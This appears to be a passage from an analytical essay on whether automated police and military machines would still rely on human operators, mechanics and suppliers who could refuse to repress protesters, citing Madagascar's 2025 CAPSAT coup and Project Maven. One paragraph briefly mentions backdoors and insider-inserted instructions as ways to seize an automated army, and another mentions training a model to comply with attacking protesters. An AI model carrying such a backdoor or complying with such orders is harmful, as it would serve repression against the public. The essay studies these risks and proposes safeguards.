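The links to the machines may also fail. During the January crackdown in Iran, the authorities cut communications so thoroughly that much of what outsiders learned came through illegal satellite equipment. Outbound phone calls resumed only on 13 January. A ruler who shuts down the mobile network to isolate protesters also cuts off any machine that relies on it. A separate network for the machines would solve that, but it would need masts, power and technicians, and protesters could attack or jam it.

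A small technical unit recently had great leverage in Madagascar. On 11 October 2025, after more than two weeks of protests, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit of administrative and technical officers, joined the crowds in the capital and said they would refuse orders to shoot. The next day the unit declared it was taking control of all the armed forces, according to AFP's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* (2025). By 14 October the president had fled.

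CAPSAT's soldiers, however, won by going out into the streets, where the rest of the army did not stop them, rather than by withholding a service. DW's *Madagascar* (2025) calls CAPSAT an elite unit and reports that it told other units to refuse to shoot as well. Remote operators in a locked building would have no weapons except the machines, and an assistant who can only advise a machine cannot order it to change sides.

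The people who could still restrain a ruler are those who control the machines' software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists backdoors, cyberattacks and instructions inserted by insiders among the ways somebody could seize an automated army. A ruler would fear such a seizure at least as much as a strike, and would probably limit access to the software to very few people, perhaps relatives.

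The operators might also stop a ruler without restoring anyone's freedom. Taha (2025) reported in *Madagascar protests* that Colonel Michael Randrianirina, the leader of a military unit, said in a national broadcast, "We have taken the power." Croissant and colleagues found that four of the six coups in their list replaced one dictator with another.

### Mechanics and suppliers

Support staff would outnumber operators by at least five to one, too many for a ruler to fill all their jobs with favourites. Support staff could also refuse, but their refusal would take longer to have an effect than the operators' would.

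| Who refuses | When the effect appears | How a ruler could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operators | Minutes to hours | Staff abroad, spare control rooms, machines that carry on without an answer |
| People who charge and move the machines | Hours to days | Automatic charging |
| Mechanics | Days to weeks | Spare machines and parts |
| Foreign suppliers | Months, or at once if they run the software | Stockpiles and domestic production |

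If 2% of the working machines broke down each day and nobody repaired them, about 70% would still work after 18 days, roughly the time from the first protests in Madagascar to the president's flight. At 5% a day, about 40% would. These rates are invented, but they suggest that a mechanics' strike might take effect too late in a short crisis and be decisive in a long one. The strike would take effect sooner if crowds also damaged machines.

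Suppliers can refuse before a crisis. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the clearest case, but its effect was limited. Executives had told staff the contract was worth $9 million, while internal documents showed Google expected it to grow to $250 million. Google gave up that business but did not promise to avoid other military work, and the Pentagon continued Maven without Google. One supplier's refusal matters most when nobody else can do the job. For robots, that may apply more to advanced chips than to motors or batteries.

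### Whether software will answer the questions

All of this assumes that the machines will keep needing people. Remote assistance is a promising job to automate because every request leaves a record of the machine's sensor data, the request itself, the person's answer and often whether the answer worked. Engineers need such records to train a model to answer the requests, just as they train humanoid robots on recordings of the people who controlled them.

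There seems to be no public example yet of a robotaxi company replacing its remote assistants with a model. So far companies have mostly improved the software so that it needs human help less often, as Waymo did after the San Francisco power cut and Woowa did with its delivery robots. For a ruler, the effect is the same whether a second model replaces the human assistants or the first no longer needs help.

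If software handled 95% of the questions that now reach a person, the number of operators on duty would fall from 700 to about 35. The number of employees would fall from 3,500 to about 175, plus a few spare, which is few enough for a ruler to know them all by name.

The strongest reason to expect people to stay is that the remaining questions are the hard ones. Koopman points out that a robotaxi has to recognise when it can't handle a situation, respond safely, and decide whether to ask for help. A model that answered its requests would have to be good exactly where the driving software is weak. If the two had learned from similar data, both could confidently make the same mistake. People can draw on a lifetime of other experience, although the assistants in Austin and San Francisco show that they make mistakes too.

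This convinces me that some people will remain, but not that there will be many of them. Thirty-five people could make all the hardest decisions in the country. Physical work is a better reason to expect larger numbers. As long as a robot needs a person to control its hands during an arrest, a police force that makes many arrests will need many operators.

An AI model that refused to help attack protesters would also provide some of the restraint that a reluctant soldier does. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies set and enforce rules against misuse, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. But a ruler who controlled a model's training could train it to comply, which is much harder to do with 150,000 police officers.

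### What the machine does when nobody answers

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants largely because mistakes are expensive. Cruise lost its driverless permits within weeks of one serious crash. A ruler does not answer to a regulator and could let machines act on guesses that a robotaxi company would not accept.

Suppose each of the 30,000 machines had one doubtful moment an hour and guessed right 95% of the time. Together they would be wrong 36,000 times a day across the country. Most of the mistakes would be trivial, such as taking the wrong side street, but some would injure people. Rulers have accepted similar trade-offs before. Chin and colleagues note that forces chosen for loyalty can be less competent and repress people indiscriminately, but that this matters little against unarmed crowds. A former mercenary in Libya recalled that his unit would kill three or four people at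 the front and the rest would run away.

Indiscriminate violence has drawbacks even for a ruler, because it hits supporters, officials' children and the remaining soldiers, and it can bring more people onto the streets. Still, a ruler in danger of losing power might well accept those drawbacks for a week.

The same ruler would find it much harder to accept a machine that stops when its operator is silent. A stopped robotaxi loses its company a fare and perhaps blocks a street, but a line of police robots that halts in front of a crowd lets the crowd through, and people may carry the robots off. A ruler therefore has a strong reason to buy machines that carry on.

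Operators' power to refuse depends on what the machines do when no one answers. A few hundred operators who walk out together can stop a fleet if its machines are set to halt, but if the machines guess and carry on, the walkout only makes them clumsier. A parliament or court that wanted to preserve this check could require police machines to stop when they lose contact, and could test this by cutting the connection without warning. The requirement would do little if the government could change the setting overnight with a software update.
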